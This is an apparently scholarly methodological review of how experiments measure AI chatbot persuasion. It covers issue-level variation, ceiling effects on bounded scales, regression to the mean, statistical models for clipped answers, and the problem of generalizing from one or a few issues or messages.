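Comparing more issues helps, as long as researchers measure movement on each. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) used 30 debate propositions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Sixty Americans had rated a larger pool beforehand, and the researchers sorted the final 30 into low, medium and high strength of opinion by how far agreement lay from neutral. Then 900 participants debated either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes, on a randomly assigned topic and side.

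GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than human opponents only when it had personal details about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. With these details, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81 percent higher than in an ordinary debate between two people. The advantage was statistically significant on topics where opinions were weak or moderately strong. On topics where opinions were strong, it was 64 percent and not significant, which looks like evidence that strong opinions are harder for AI to change.

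The evidence is weaker than it looks. The 95 percent interval for high-strength topics runs from a 15 percent decrease in the odds to a 216 percent increase, which includes the overall estimate of an 81 percent increase. In the analysis Salvi and colleagues originally planned, GPT-4's advantage was significant at all three levels of opinion strength. A more fundamental problem is that this advantage is relative to human debaters. If strong opinions made humans and GPT-4 equally less persuasive, the advantage could stay the same while participants barely changed their opinions. The measure of strength also does not separate firm opinions from extreme ones, so participants may have had less room to move on the scale for high-strength topics.

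Aldahoul and colleagues, who revised their study with models from 2026, report opinion change by topic. Each of 1,523 Americans considered proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, the researchers randomized whether each person first chatted with a model for three minutes, and with which kind. On taxes, the odds of taking the conservative side were 1.68 times as high among people whose model leaned conservative on that topic as among people whose model leaned liberal. The ratios were 1.46 for gun control, 1.45 for immigration and 1.23 for policing, the only one that was not statistically significant.

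The data don't show that AI can change minds about taxes but not about policing. The difference between those two topics has a p-value of roughly 0.12, calculated from the published p-values, so it could easily be due to chance. Each topic also consisted of just two proposals, and another pair of tax proposals might have given a different result. The ratios include many conversations in which the model had no instruction to take a side, and those had no detectable effect. All four topics are prominent and partisan, so the ranking provides little evidence about salience even if it is real.

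### Groups that move in parallel

The updating formula often wrongly predicts that people who start further from a message's position will move more. Take the earlier foreign aid example, in which Democrats average 62 and Republicans 34, and suppose a message supports a position of 90. If *k* is 0.2 for everyone, Democrats should move 5.6 points and Republicans 11.2. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, the political scientist Alexander Coppock draws on many survey experiments to argue that opposing groups usually move in the same direction by about the same amount, so the gap between them stays roughly the same.

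A different formula fits this pattern better. Suppose each new fact multiplies everyone's odds that a policy works by the same number. If that number is 1.5, a person who sees a 30 percent chance that the policy works moves to 39 percent, and a person who sees a 60 percent chance moves to 69 percent, so both move 9 points. Under this formula, a fact has less effect on someone if she has heard it before or considers it weak evidence, but not because she holds an opposing view.

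Neither formula fits all the results from AI experiments. People who initially disagreed moved further in the British conversation experiments, as the weighted average implies, but somewhat less in Bai and colleagues' experiments. Aldahoul and colleagues also found that participants moved more towards their own party's side.

Democrats and Republicans can move by similar amounts on each issue even if both move more on some issues than on others. Both could move 8 points on veterans' healthcare and 2 on affirmative action, for example. When both sides move only a little, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as having already heard the arguments, than resistance from committed partisans on the opposing side, which is a popular explanation for why polarized issues are hard to move. If that resistance were the cause, one side should move a normal amount and the other hardly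 at all.

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) found small effects across 59 experiments on political advertising, whatever the message, sender or audience. All the advertisements came from the 2016 presidential race, so the results show that effects can be consistently small on a widely followed subject but leave open whether they would be on an obscure one.

### Do low-salience issues really move more?

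It is well established that AI persuasion varies by issue, at least for the issues tested. People plausibly move more on low-salience issues, but the evidence is mostly a handful of comparisons between issues that also differ in polarization, wording and starting opinion. Results from the Canadian and Polish elections show that large effects are possible even in very prominent contests.

Adding participants would not remove the uncertainty that comes from testing only a few issues. If an experiment compares five low-salience issues with five high-salience ones, and effects vary between issues for other reasons with a standard deviation of 2.32 points, as in the single-message experiment, the difference between the two groups' averages has a standard error of 2.32 × √(1/5 + 1/5), or about 1.5 points. This holds even if the researchers measure the effect on every issue perfectly. A real difference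 of 2 points could be estimated as about zero or 4 points.

Salience is difficult to assign at random because it describes how much attention a whole society pays to an issue, and researchers cannot make gun control obscure for half of their participants. Familiarity is easier to vary. Researchers could choose a little-known issue, give a random half of the participants balanced reading on it for several weeks, and then have the same AI try to persuade everyone. If the readers' opinions moved less, prior information would be the cause. Another group could learn only where the party leaders stand, which would separate the effect of information from that of partisanship on a single issue.

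Until someone runs such experiments, familiarity is a better-supported explanation than salience. It has a clear mechanism, and the contrast between Biden and Trump supports it within a single race. Low salience is probably a useful warning that a study's average effect may be high, because people tend to know less about issues that get little attention. But it predicts the effect on any particular issue poorly, since people may still judge an obscure question by a firm moral conviction or an old party loyalty.

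## Ceiling and floor effects

Strong priors, familiar arguments and party loyalty can all make an opinion hard to change. An opinion near either end of the scale can look just as fixed, even when the person holding it is easy to persuade.

### How the scale hides persuasion

Suppose a chatbot always closes a fifth of the distance between a person's opinion and full agreement. Someone who starts at 50 has 50 points of headroom and moves 10 points, to 60. Someone who starts at 90 has 10 points of headroom and moves 2, to 92. For a starting point *b*,

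movement = 0.2 × (100 − *b*).

The chatbot is equally persuasive in both conversations, but the measured effect would be five times as large for a stance that people rate at 50 as for one they rate at 90. A message that pushes ratings down has the same problem at the bottom of the scale. Headroom is then *b* itself, so a person who starts at 10 falls by only 2.

A 1–7 scale can hide more, because it accepts only whole numbers. The same chatbot would produce these answers:

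| First answer | Headroom | A fifth of it | New opinion | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.6 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 5.4 | 5 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.2 | 6.2 | 6 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

People who answer 5 or 6 can become more favorable without changing their answers. In a large group this rounding partly averages out, because some people who answer 5 are close to 5.5 and a small shift moves them to 6. People who already answer 7 have no higher answer to give.

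The chatbot in this example has less effect as people approach full agreement, but a scale can also understate the effect of a chatbot that never becomes less persuasive. *Systematic Measurement Error on Bounded Scales*, a page of teaching materials on measurement, treats a rating as an underlying opinion cut off at the ends of the scale, so an opinion of 105 is recorded as 100. Suppose underlying opinions follow a bell curve with an average of 80 and a standard deviation of 25, and a chatbot raises all of them by 10 points. About 21 percent of people are at 100 before the conversation and 34 percent after it. Ratings can't rise above 100, so the survey records an effect of about 7.2 points instead of 10. If the average opinion starts at 50, few people are at either end and the survey records 9.5.

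As a rule of thumb, clipping reduces the effect by roughly the share of people at the ends of the scale, averaged over the two groups. According to the teaching page, clipping could produce a null result. Its example has a control group with a true average of 50, a treated group with a true average of 75 and a standard deviation of 20. The warning seems too pessimistic, because by the same arithmetic the survey would still record 24 of the 25 points. Clipping greatly reduces the effect only when many people answer at the end of the scale, so the page's advice to report how many do is sound.

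### A full scale and full agreement

When someone gives a stance the maximum rating of 100 both before and after talking with a chatbot, the ratings don't show whether their opinion changed. Suppose two people both give 100 to the stance that the U.S. should not decrease foreign aid spending. One wants spending to stay where it is, but the conversation convinces her that the country should double its aid. She gives 100 again, because the scale has no higher rating to record the change. The other is already completely convinced that a cut would be wrong and has no view on whether to increase aid. The conversation doesn't change his opinion, so his second 100 is accurate.

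A researcher can't distinguish these two people with the original question, but she could ask how much the country should spend, how certain they are, or whether they would do something about it. In the petition experiments, most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the petition. Persuasion beyond the end of an attitude scale would produce this pattern, but supporters may also have signed simply because someone asked them.

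A small movement near the top of the scale can be a real change of opinion that was measured correctly. Under the weighted average from the discussion of priors, with *k* at 0.2 and a message that supports a position of 100, a person closes a fifth of the distance to 100. Someone who starts at 90 moves to 92, so her opinion has changed by 2 points and the scale records all of it. Small movements can also be real on questions that people answer with "agree" or "disagree". Guisinger and Saunders measured the room for persuasion on each of their issues as the share of the control group who opposed the experts' view or had no opinion. If that share is 15 percent, even a perfect message can't convert more than 15 percent of the public.

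Researchers also use "ceiling" to mean a limit on how persuasive a persuader can be, which would exist even if the response scale had no maximum. In 2024, Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that single messages from language models were approaching a ceiling of about 12 points, because larger models were barely more persuasive than much smaller ones.

### Strong and weak persuaders look alike near the top

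Suppose a weak chatbot moves people 20 percent of the remaining distance to the top of a 0–100 scale, and a strong one moves them 30 percent. Among people who start at 50, the effects are 10 and 15 points. Among people who start at 90, they are 2 and 3. The difference between the chatbots shrinks from 5 points to 1, and detecting it takes about 25 times as many participants if answers vary equally in both groups. Answers near a ceiling usually vary less, which offsets some of this increase. On a 1–7 scale, a person at 6 would answer 6 again after talking with either chatbot, because a shift of 0.2 or 0.3 points is too small to change a whole-number answer.

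The British conversation experiments show the same kind of compression. Hackenburg and colleagues compared an average set-up with the most persuasive ones. They trained a statistical model to predict attitude change from the combination of AI model, extra training, instructions and personalization, and picked the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. They then reported the actual effect of those conversations.

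| | All participants | People who disagreed at first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average set-up | 9.4 | 15.2 | 5.8 |
| Most persuasive set-ups | 15.9 | 26.5 | 10.6 |
| Difference | 6.5 | 11.3 | |

(The figure of 26.5 comes from the preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues. The accepted manuscript has 26.1, but also describes the effect as 74.3 percent above 15.2, which gives 26.5.)

A better choice of model and instructions added 11.3 points among people who disagreed and 6.5 among all participants. Researchers who recruited mostly supporters would have found an even smaller difference, and might have concluded that this choice hardly matters.

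### How much of the gap is headroom?

Headroom could explain all of the larger effect among participants who initially disagreed. In these experiments, average agreement after a conversation minus the average effect is about 61, so the average participant had about 39 points of headroom. An effect of 9.4 points is 24 percent of that headroom, and an effect of 15.9 points is 41 percent. If participants who disagreed moved by the same percentages of their own headroom, effects of 15.2 and 26.5 points would imply starting averages of about 37 and 35. Both are plausible for people on the lower side of the scale. If they actually started at 30, they moved slightly less, relative to their headroom, than the average participant.

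The end of the scale explains much less of the gap if it only stops people from moving past 100. If a chatbot would move everybody 15.2 points given enough room, only people who start above 84.8 would move less than that. If 30 percent of participants disagree and the rest are spread evenly between 50 and 100, the overall effect would be about 13.6 points, and this limit would account for 1.6 of the 5.8 points between the two groups. For the most persuasive set-ups, it would account for about 5 of the 10.6 points. Both figures would be higher if more people started at exactly 100.

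The scale itself probably accounts for a quarter to a half of the gap, and the rest comes from people whose opinions really did change less. For example, a supporter at 75 has room for a 15-point gain but may gain only 7 because she already accepts most of what the chatbot tells her. That part of the gap would remain even on a perfect scale.

### Regression to the mean

Splitting people by their first answer brings back *regression to the mean*, the problem with Orchinik and Rand's before-to-after changes. People whose first answer was low or high partly by chance drift back towards the middle when they answer again.

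If the average answer is *m* and the correlation between first and second answers is *r*, a person whose first answer is *x* will, without any persuasion, give on average

*m* + *r*(*x* − *m*),

provided that answers are equally spread out both times. With an average of 60 and a correlation of 0.9, people who first answer 90 will average 87 the second time, and people who first answer 10 will average 15.

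A regression from the second British experiment shows how misleading this can be. Among people who had a persuasive conversation with an open-weight model that had no extra persuasion training, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the second answer averaged 19.60 + 0.79 × the first answer. The regression doesn't include a control group, so this example assumes that one would have followed the formula above.

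| First answer | Second answer with AI | Second answer without AI (supposed) | Before-to-after change | Effect against control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27.5 | 15 | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| 50 | 59.1 | 51 | 9.1 | 8.1 |
| 90 | 90.7 | 87 | 0.7 | 3.7 |

The AI raised the answers of people who started at 90 by 3.7 points, but downward drift cancelled most of that gain, so their before-to-after change was almost zero and looked like a severe ceiling effect. Among people who started at 10, the drift went in the same direction as the persuasion and added 5 points to the before-to-after change.

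A control group removes the problem if the researchers select it by the same rule. When they randomly assign people who first answered below 50, the treated and control groups contain the same proportion of accidental low answers and drift upwards by the same amount, so subtracting one average from the other leaves the effect of the AI. The control group therefore has to give a first answer too, and researchers can't compare the selected treated people with the whole control group. Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion against a control group and adjusted for first answers, so drift should not have inflated their 15.2 points.

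*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that studies treat both change within a person and differences between groups as strong evidence of persuasion, which is risky when participants were selected because they disagreed.

### What Anthropic's chart and control can show

Anthropic published a chart of how much people's ratings changed at each starting score from 1 to 7. Most people either gave the same rating again or moved up by 1. Anthropic suspects anchoring, in which people stick close to their first rating. The coarse scale is another possible reason, because a chatbot that closed a fifth of the distance to 7 would also move everyone by 0 or 1 once ratings were rounded to whole numbers.

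The chart can't show how much a ceiling reduced persuasion. People who start at either end of the scale can only stay there or move toward the middle. Even if participants read nothing and some of them picked a slightly different number the second time, the average rating would rise among those who started at 1 and fall among those who started at 7. Epstein (2025) points out in a thesis that a bounded scale creates such asymmetries in any study of change. A second chart, for people who rated the same claims twice without reading an argument, would show how much of the pattern was due to the scale and to chance.

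In Anthropic's control condition, which tests something different, people read arguments by Claude 2 against indisputable facts. People who accept that water freezes at 0°C start at the top of the scale, and a successful argument against it would move them down, so they have nearly the whole scale to move along. Almost nobody moved, and a ceiling or floor effect can't explain that. The result shows that having room to move isn't enough to produce persuasion. It is also some evidence that participants weren't just agreeing with whatever they had last read, although people may be more willing to humor a researcher about space policy than about the freezing point of water.

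If Anthropic had used arguments *for* the claim about water's freezing point, the result would also have been about zero, but because participants' agreement ratings had no room to rise.

### Remedies and what they cost

A researcher who finds a small effect on a popular stance should first check whether a ceiling caused it. Simonsohn (2014), in *Ceiling Effects and Replications*, did this in a dispute over whether thoughts of cleanliness make people's moral judgments less harsh. A replication had found no effect, and about 41 percent of its answers were at the top of the scale, compared with 23 percent in the original study. Simone Schnall, the original author, argued that a ceiling had hidden the effect. Simonsohn compared the full spread of answers in the treated and control groups instead of their averages, because a real effect hidden by a ceiling should still make the groups differ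 below it. In one of the two replications, about 60 percent of answers lay between 4 and 6 on a scale that ended at 7, and the groups did not differ there either.

The same comparison would work for AI persuasion, but it would miss the effect of a message that strengthened only the views of committed supporters, because people below the ceiling are mostly those who agree less. Dropping everyone at the ceiling is worse. In Simonsohn's simulations, it could cut the chance of detecting a real effect from 50 to 20 percent.

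**Choosing issues with moderate support** avoids most of the problem before the experiment starts, but the results then don't cover popular or unpopular stances. Guisinger and Saunders warn that selecting for movable opinion hides the issues on which attitudes have hardened. A moderate average can also mislead. If half the public rates a stance at 5 and the other half at 95, the average is 50, but half the people can move up by only 5 points.

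Selecting issues with moderate support may not change the measured effect much. In the first British experiment, GPT-4o moved opinion by 8.8 points on ten stances that Hackenburg and colleagues had chosen for moderate support, and by 9.0 points on a much wider set chosen without that criterion. However, average agreement with the wider set was only about 61 without persuasion, so the average person also had plenty of room to agree more with those stances.

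**Recruiting only people who disagree** gives everyone room to move, as in the ChatGPT experiment on economists' views, but it measures persuasion only among those people. A campaign that applied the 15.2-point figure to the whole British sample would overestimate its effect by more than 60 percent. Recruiting this way is also expensive, because if 30 percent of people disagree, finding 1,000 of them means screening about 3,300.

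Selecting people this way requires asking their opinion first, which might make them reluctant to change it later. Evidence from other survey experiments suggests that this is a small problem. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) cite a 2021 study which found that asking for opinions beforehand makes estimates more precise without biasing them. They tested that conclusion in six classic political science experiments with 13,163 Americans, and they state their result in the paper's title, *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*. Long conversations with a chatbot might still differ from those experiments.

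Dividing the effect by the headroom works if a chatbot closes the same fraction of the remaining distance for everyone, since gains of 10 points out of 50 and 2 points out of 10 both become 20 percent. But if the chatbot moves everyone by 5 points, dividing gives 10 percent for people at 50 and 50 percent for people at 90, which makes supporters look far easier to persuade. Simonsohn found a similar fault in Schnall's analysis, which expressed effects as percentages of the baseline and found smaller effects where baselines were higher. A gain of 1 point is 50 percent of 2 but 11 percent of 9, so percentages shrink as the baseline rises even if there is no ceiling. When he used differences in points, the pattern disappeared.

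Dividing by headroom also fails for individuals. For a person who moves from 98 to 90, the result is −400 percent, and for a person who starts at 100 it is undefined. Researchers should instead divide a group's average effect by its average headroom, and also report the effect in points. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, people who already supported the policy moved somewhat more than those who didn't, so researchers shouldn't assume that movement is always proportional to headroom.

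A finer scale, such as one that runs to 100, records small movements that a 1–7 scale misses, but a person who completely supports a claim will choose the top answer on either. Making room at the top requires new answers or new questions. *Evidence‐Based Survey Design* (2020) recommends adding more positive options and labeling the points of the scale. Averaging several questions can also leave room, because someone who gives 100 for supporting a policy might give only 80 for expecting good consequences, and the second answer can still rise.

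Asking several questions makes the survey longer and the results hard to compare with older ones. It can also still leave too little room for answers to rise, if people answer all the questions near the top. In simulations of such scales, *Does our instrument include the right response options* found that the bias depended on the number of answer options, the number of lopsided questions and the share of people at the top. Researchers therefore can't judge whether a scale is adequate from a single cut-off, such as 15 percent of answers at the maximum.

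**A Tobit model** tries to undo the clipping with statistics. It assumes that each person has an underlying opinion,

opinion = *a* + effect × (1 if treated, 0 if not) + error,

where the errors follow a bell curve, and it reads a recorded 100 as "100 or more". From the share of people at 100 and the spread of everyone else, it estimates how far the underlying opinions moved. In the earlier example with an average of 80, the recorded effect was 7.2 points and a Tobit model would recover the true 10.

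Tobit would give the same 10 points even if everyone at 100 agreed in full and had nothing further to change. In that case, 7.2 is the correct effect and the rest comes from the model's assumptions. Schnall made a related objection when Simonsohn's Tobit analysis also found almost no effect in the replications. She argued that the model relies on assumptions and that a null result remains inconclusive with so many extreme answers. Tobit is most useful as a check. If it gives nearly the same effect as the simple difference in averages, clipping probably isn't important.

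**An ordinal model** suits a 1–7 scale better. It treats the answers as ordered categories and estimates the boundaries between them, so it doesn't assume that the step from 6 to 7 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. The usual version expresses the effect as an odds ratio. A ratio of 1.5 means the chance of a favorable answer rises from 50 to 60 percent, or from 90 to 93 percent, so the same ratio can describe a large change in the middle and a small one near the top.

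Odds ratios are easy to misread. Aldahoul and colleagues also report effects in percentage points, and in their data an odds ratio of about 1.6 corresponds to an average effect of only 3.5 points. For a person equally likely to give either answer, that ratio would mean a rise from 50 to 62 percent. The average effect is probably much smaller because most participants were already very likely to give one particular answer.

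## What one issue or a few can show

Suppose a research team avoids ceiling effects by choosing an issue with moderate support, such as foreign aid. The team tests one AI message on 10,000 people and finds an effect of 10 points. That estimate is precise, but the team can't tell from it what produced the effect. The message may be unusually good, people may change their minds about foreign aid easily, or this kind of argument may happen to suit this issue. Every treated participant read the same message about the same issue, so adding another 10,000 participants would only make the estimate for that combination more precise.

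### Several messages per issue

Adding a second issue doesn't help much if it also has only one message. In this hypothetical example, an AI writes three messages on each of two issues. The figures are true effects in points, with no error.

| | Statistics | Personal story | Expert opinion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign aid | 10 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Death penalty | 2 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Average | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 |

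A team that tested only the statistical messages would report 10 points for foreign aid and 2 for the death penalty, and conclude that opinion on foreign aid is much easier to move. A team that tested only the stories would report 5 and 7 and conclude the opposite. The averages, 6 and 4, differ by only 2 points.

With the full table, the team can also break down the 10 points. The overall average is 5, and foreign aid and statistical messages are each 1 point above it. Adding these differences to the average gives 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 points, so the other 3 come from this particular combination of issue and message. Statistics may suit foreign aid especially well, or the AI may just have written one very good text. The team would need several statistical messages about foreign aid to find out which.

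In the single-message experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of 3.42 points between messages' effects. If two issues were equally easy to move and each had one message, the difference between their effects would have a standard deviation of 3.42 × √2, or 4.8 points, however many people took part. The experiment had an average of 72 AI messages per issue, which reduces that standard deviation to about 0.6 points. But the experiment had only one human-written message per issue, so a weak result for that message could be due to the issue or the text.

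In a conversation, the AI writes new text for each participant, so one unusually persuasive phrase affects the results less. But if a model brings up the same striking statistic in nearly every conversation about foreign aid, the effect of that statistic will look like a property of the issue.

### Randomizing texts does not isolate one feature

Researchers often want to know which features make a message persuasive, for example whether statistics persuade better than stories. Randomly assigning people to texts makes the readers of each text alike on average, but the texts can still differ in many other ways. Fong and Grimmer (2023) show in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* that these differences can bias the comparison. They call the feature of interest a *latent treatment* because researchers can change it only by changing the text, which may change other features too.

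They define the effect of such a feature as an average over everything else a text might contain:

effect = Σ [response(feature present, *b*) − response(feature absent, *b*)] × Pr(*b*),

where *b* stands for the other relevant features of the text and Pr(*b*) is how common they are. Suppose the only other relevant feature is tone, and half of all texts are hopeful and half grim. These are the effects on opinion:

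| | Without statistics | With statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Grim text | 0 | 0 |
| Hopeful text | 3 | 7 |

Suppose a hopeful text is 3 points more persuasive than a grim one, and adding statistics raises the hopeful text's effect by 4 points but the grim text's by nothing. The average effect of statistics is then 2 points. A team that compares a hopeful text with statistics to a grim text without them will find a 7-point difference and attribute all of it to statistics. Fong and Grimmer call this *aliasing*. A team that compares hopeful texts with and without statistics will find a 4-point difference, which is correct for hopeful texts but twice the average effect. Even perfect randomization prevents neither problem.

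Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles with text-based treatments in two leading political science journals from 2015 to 2019. In 29 of them, a feature of the text other than the one being studied could have caused the effect, and 47 used only one text per condition.

They address this by using many texts per condition and measuring the features that might interfere. They used this method in an experiment on whether information about earlier American legal commitments makes Americans more willing to support protesters in Hong Kong. The information had a substantial effect, both in the original experiment and when they repeated it.

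An AI can easily write a thousand texts, but generating more texts from the same instruction averages out only the random differences between them, not the patterns they share. If a model writes longer and drier texts whenever a researcher asks for statistics, all thousand texts with statistics will tend to be longer and drier too. The researcher would have to vary length and tone separately, or measure them and adjust for them.

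### An old objection

Psychologists were arguing about this problem long before chatbots existed. According to the Brunswik Society (2022), Egon Brunswik accused his fellow psychologists of a "double standard" because they carefully checked how they had sampled people but generalized to conditions outside the laboratory without any such check.

*The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (Clark, 1973) gives the best-known version of the argument, which is about words. Suppose a psychologist times 100 people as they read ten nouns and ten verbs, and finds that they read the nouns faster. A standard analysis treats the people as a sample from a larger population, but treats the words as a *fixed effect*, meaning that these 20 words are the only ones of interest. The result then applies only to those 20 words, and the fallacy is to claim it for nouns and verbs in general.

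Clark proposed a test that takes both samples into account. The psychologist calculates an *F* statistic, which measures how large a difference is relative to chance variation, once across people (*F*₁) and once across words (*F*₂). She then combines them:

min *F*′ = *F*₁ × *F*₂ / (*F*₁ + *F*₂).

In many experiments a value of about 4 or more is statistically significant. If *F*₁ is 20 and *F*₂ is 3, the combined value is 2.6. Testing a hundred times as many people might raise *F*₁ to 2,000, but the combined value would still be just under 3. It can never exceed the smaller of *F*₁ and *F*₂, so a large sample of people can't make up for an inconsistent result across words.

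*More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (Forster and Dickinson, 1976) used simulations to test what happens when either kind of variation is ignored. Tests based on only one of the two statistics could produce at least ten times as many false positives as intended in extreme cases. Clark's test was very conservative when words differed little from one another, so it could miss real effects.

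Jackson and Jacobs (1983), in *Generalizing about Messages*, applied the argument to research on communication. They wanted researchers to use several messages per condition and treat them as a random sample in the analysis. Morley suggested that each study could use one message and that later reviews could combine the results. *The Search for Reliable Generalizations About Messages* (1988) replies that using several messages within a study is more dependable and efficient.

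Morley's idea has some appeal for AI persuasion research because many teams run similar experiments on different issues. But if most teams choose issues on which opinion moves easily, the average across their experiments will also be too high.

Jackson and Jacobs advised researchers to use several messages per condition and to treat them as a random sample. *Changing Conceptions of "Message Effects"* (1999), a review of 24 years of articles in one communication journal, found that studies with only one message per condition had become less common. Researchers who used several messages still rarely treated them as a random sample, and *The Messages Replication Factor* (1994) describes the choice between treating messages as fixed or random as controversial.

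Social psychologists had the same problem when they used people as stimuli. *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (Wells and Windschitl, 1999) describes contradictory studies of whether jurors believe child witnesses. In the usual experiment, one child and one adult read out the same testimony on video. Some studies found the child less credible, some more credible, and some found no difference. When Wells and two other colleagues filmed 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, credibility varied far more within each age group than between the groups. The earlier studies had mostly compared two individuals rather than two age groups.

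For such studies, Wells and Windschitl say, the "functional sample size" is one, regardless of the number of participants. They also warn of what they call diametrical error, a significant result in the wrong direction. Suppose 14 adults are on average more credible than 14 children, but about half of each group overlaps with the other. In 21 of the 196 possible pairs of one child and one adult, the child is more credible. An experimenter who picks a pair at random has an 11 percent chance of getting the direction wrong. If she does, recruiting more jurors makes the wrong result more likely to be statistically significant.

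Even experts often overlook the problem of using one example to represent a whole category. Wells and Windschitl emailed psychologists a description of an invented study in which a man and a woman asked strangers for directions. Fewer than 15 percent of faculty members objected that the study used only one man and one woman. When the description named them as Frank Miller and Judy Tendore, 63 percent did. Papers on persuasion may benefit from similarly specific wording. "People resisted the AI on a polarized issue" sounds like a general finding, but if the sentence names gun control, readers are more likely to ask whether the result also holds for abortion.

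Their warning about confounding applies when the stimulus itself represents the category under study, as when a team compares one low-salience issue, such as veterans' healthcare, with one high-salience issue, such as affirmative action. If a team instead compares two AI models on foreign aid, the issue is the same for both, so it can't explain the difference between them. The difference might still be larger or smaller on another issue.

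A study can face this objection even with a very large sample of people. Mitterer (2022), in *A "names-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in studies of name-based racial discrimination*, criticizes a study that used only ten names in emails to more than 250,000 people. The study found that people replied less often to senders with names associated with a Black identity. Its researchers repeated the analysis leaving out one name at a time, much as Hackenburg and colleagues did with petitions, but Mitterer recommends a statistical model that includes variation between names.

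### How often a single-issue estimate misses the typical effect

Clifford and Rainey (2025), in *The Limits (and Strengths) of Single-Topic Experiments*, calculate how misleading a single issue can be. On issue *j*, the true treatment effect δⱼ equals the typical effect plus a deviation specific to that issue:

δⱼ = typical effect + ψⱼ.

The deviations have a mean of zero across the population of issues and a between-issue standard deviation of τ. If τ is zero, the effect is the same on every issue, so a study can estimate it using any one of them.

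Now suppose *N* people take part in an experiment on one issue, half of them in the control group, and answers have a standard deviation of σ. Each group's average has a squared standard error of σ² / (*N*/2), and the squared errors of the two groups add up. The standard error of the effect is therefore

SE = √(4σ²/*N*) = 2σ/√*N*.

This is the figure that researchers normally publish. It covers the luck of which people ended up in which group, but not the luck of which issue the researchers used. If they drew the issue at random, the estimate differs from the typical effect for both reasons. The two errors are independent, so their squares add up again:

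SE for the typical effect = √(SE² + τ²).

Dividing this by the usual standard error gives the factor *c* by which the usual interval is too narrow:

*c* = √(1 + τ²/SE²) = √(1 + *N*τ²/4σ²).

A normal 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side. Measured in the larger standard errors that matter here, it extends only 1.96/*c*. The chance that it contains the typical effect is therefore

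coverage = 2Φ(1.96/*c*) − 1,

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

Clifford and Rainey took realistic values from an experiment on party cues that used a seven-point scale. The values were σ = 1.87 and τ = 0.18, or about 31 and 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. With 1,000 participants, the usual standard error is 2 × 1.87/√1,000 = 0.118. The standard error for the typical effect is √(0.118² + 0.18²) = 0.215, so *c*, the ratio of the two, is about 1.82. The published interval is therefore only 55 percent as wide as it should be, and it contains the typical effect 72 percent of the time instead of 95.

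The problem is similar in size for AI persuasion. If the standard deviation is 2.32 points for effects across issues, as in the single-message experiment, and 25 points for people's answers, the 95 percent confidence interval from an experiment with 1,000 people on one random issue would contain the average effect across issues about 73 percent of the time.

Researchers often choose an issue because they expect a large effect. Clifford and Rainey also consider an issue whose true effect is one standard deviation above the typical effect, at the 84th percentile. The estimate is then on average 0.18 higher than the typical effect, or 1.52 of the usual standard errors. With 1,000 participants, the confidence interval contains the typical effect about 67 percent of the time.

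Coverage falls as the experiment grows. The last row of this table extends their formulas to 10,000 people.

| Participants | Width of usual interval, as share of width needed | Coverage, random issue | Coverage, issue picked for a large effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 92% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 72% | 67% |
| 3,000 | 35% | 51% | 25% |
| 10,000 | 20% | 31% | 0.2% |

Adding participants narrows the interval around the true effect on the issue tested. It doesn't bring that effect any closer to the typical effect across issues, so the narrower interval is less likely to contain the typical effect. With 100 people, the interval is so wide that it usually contains both.

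Larger experiments still estimate the typical effect more accurately. For a random issue, the total standard error falls from 0.42 with 100 people to 0.22 with 1,000 and 0.18 with 10,000. Most of the improvement comes by 1,000 people because adding participants can't bring the error below τ. Coverage gets worse as experiments grow because the published interval keeps shrinking after the total error has nearly stopped falling.

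A single issue can also mislead a researcher about the direction of the typical effect. Suppose that effect is zero, and she concludes that it is positive whenever the whole interval lies above zero. She should be wrong 2.5 percent of the time. With 1,000 people and these values of σ and τ, she is wrong about 14 percent of the time if the issue is chosen at random and 33 percent if it is picked for a large effect.

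### From one issue to a few

Averaging over *K* random issues reduces the between-issue part of the error from τ to τ/√*K*. But with only a few issues, researchers can't estimate τ reliably, so they don't know how wide the interval should be.

Chen and colleagues found effects of 20.3 and 13.6 percentage points on two issues. If a researcher treats these issues as a random sample from a larger population of issues, the standard 95 percent interval for the typical effect runs from about −26 to 60 points. The chatbots were clearly persuasive on both issues, so the negative lower end is no reason to suspect that they push people the other way. The interval is so wide because two effects are almost no guide to how much effects vary across the population. Ten issues with the same average and spread would give an interval of about 14 to 20 points.

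A few issues are also too few to compare categories of issues. Wells and Windschitl point out that if two groups of stimuli don't really differ, and a researcher tests two from each, there is a one in three chance that both from one group will score higher than both from the other. The same applies when a study compares two low-salience issues with two high-salience ones. The chance is 10 percent with three issues on each side and less than 1 percent with five. If both issues in one category show larger effects than both in the other, that is therefore weak evidence that the categories differ, even if every effect is highly significant.

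For years, psychologists studied the "risky shift", the apparent tendency of groups to take riskier decisions than individuals. According to *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* (2015), this research rested almost entirely on one set of stimuli that turned out to be highly unrepresentative. Repeating an AI experiment with new people but the same ten stances has the same weakness, because those stances may also be unrepresentative.

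In *Stimulus Plots* (2025), Simonsohn argues that researchers should choose stimuli that help to show *why* an effect occurs, rather than rely on a large random sample. Five to ten carefully chosen stimuli can be more than enough for that, provided that researchers look at each result. He traces the demand for representative stimuli to a 1964 paper by Coleman, and argues that psychologists have thought about stimulus selection the wrong way ever since.

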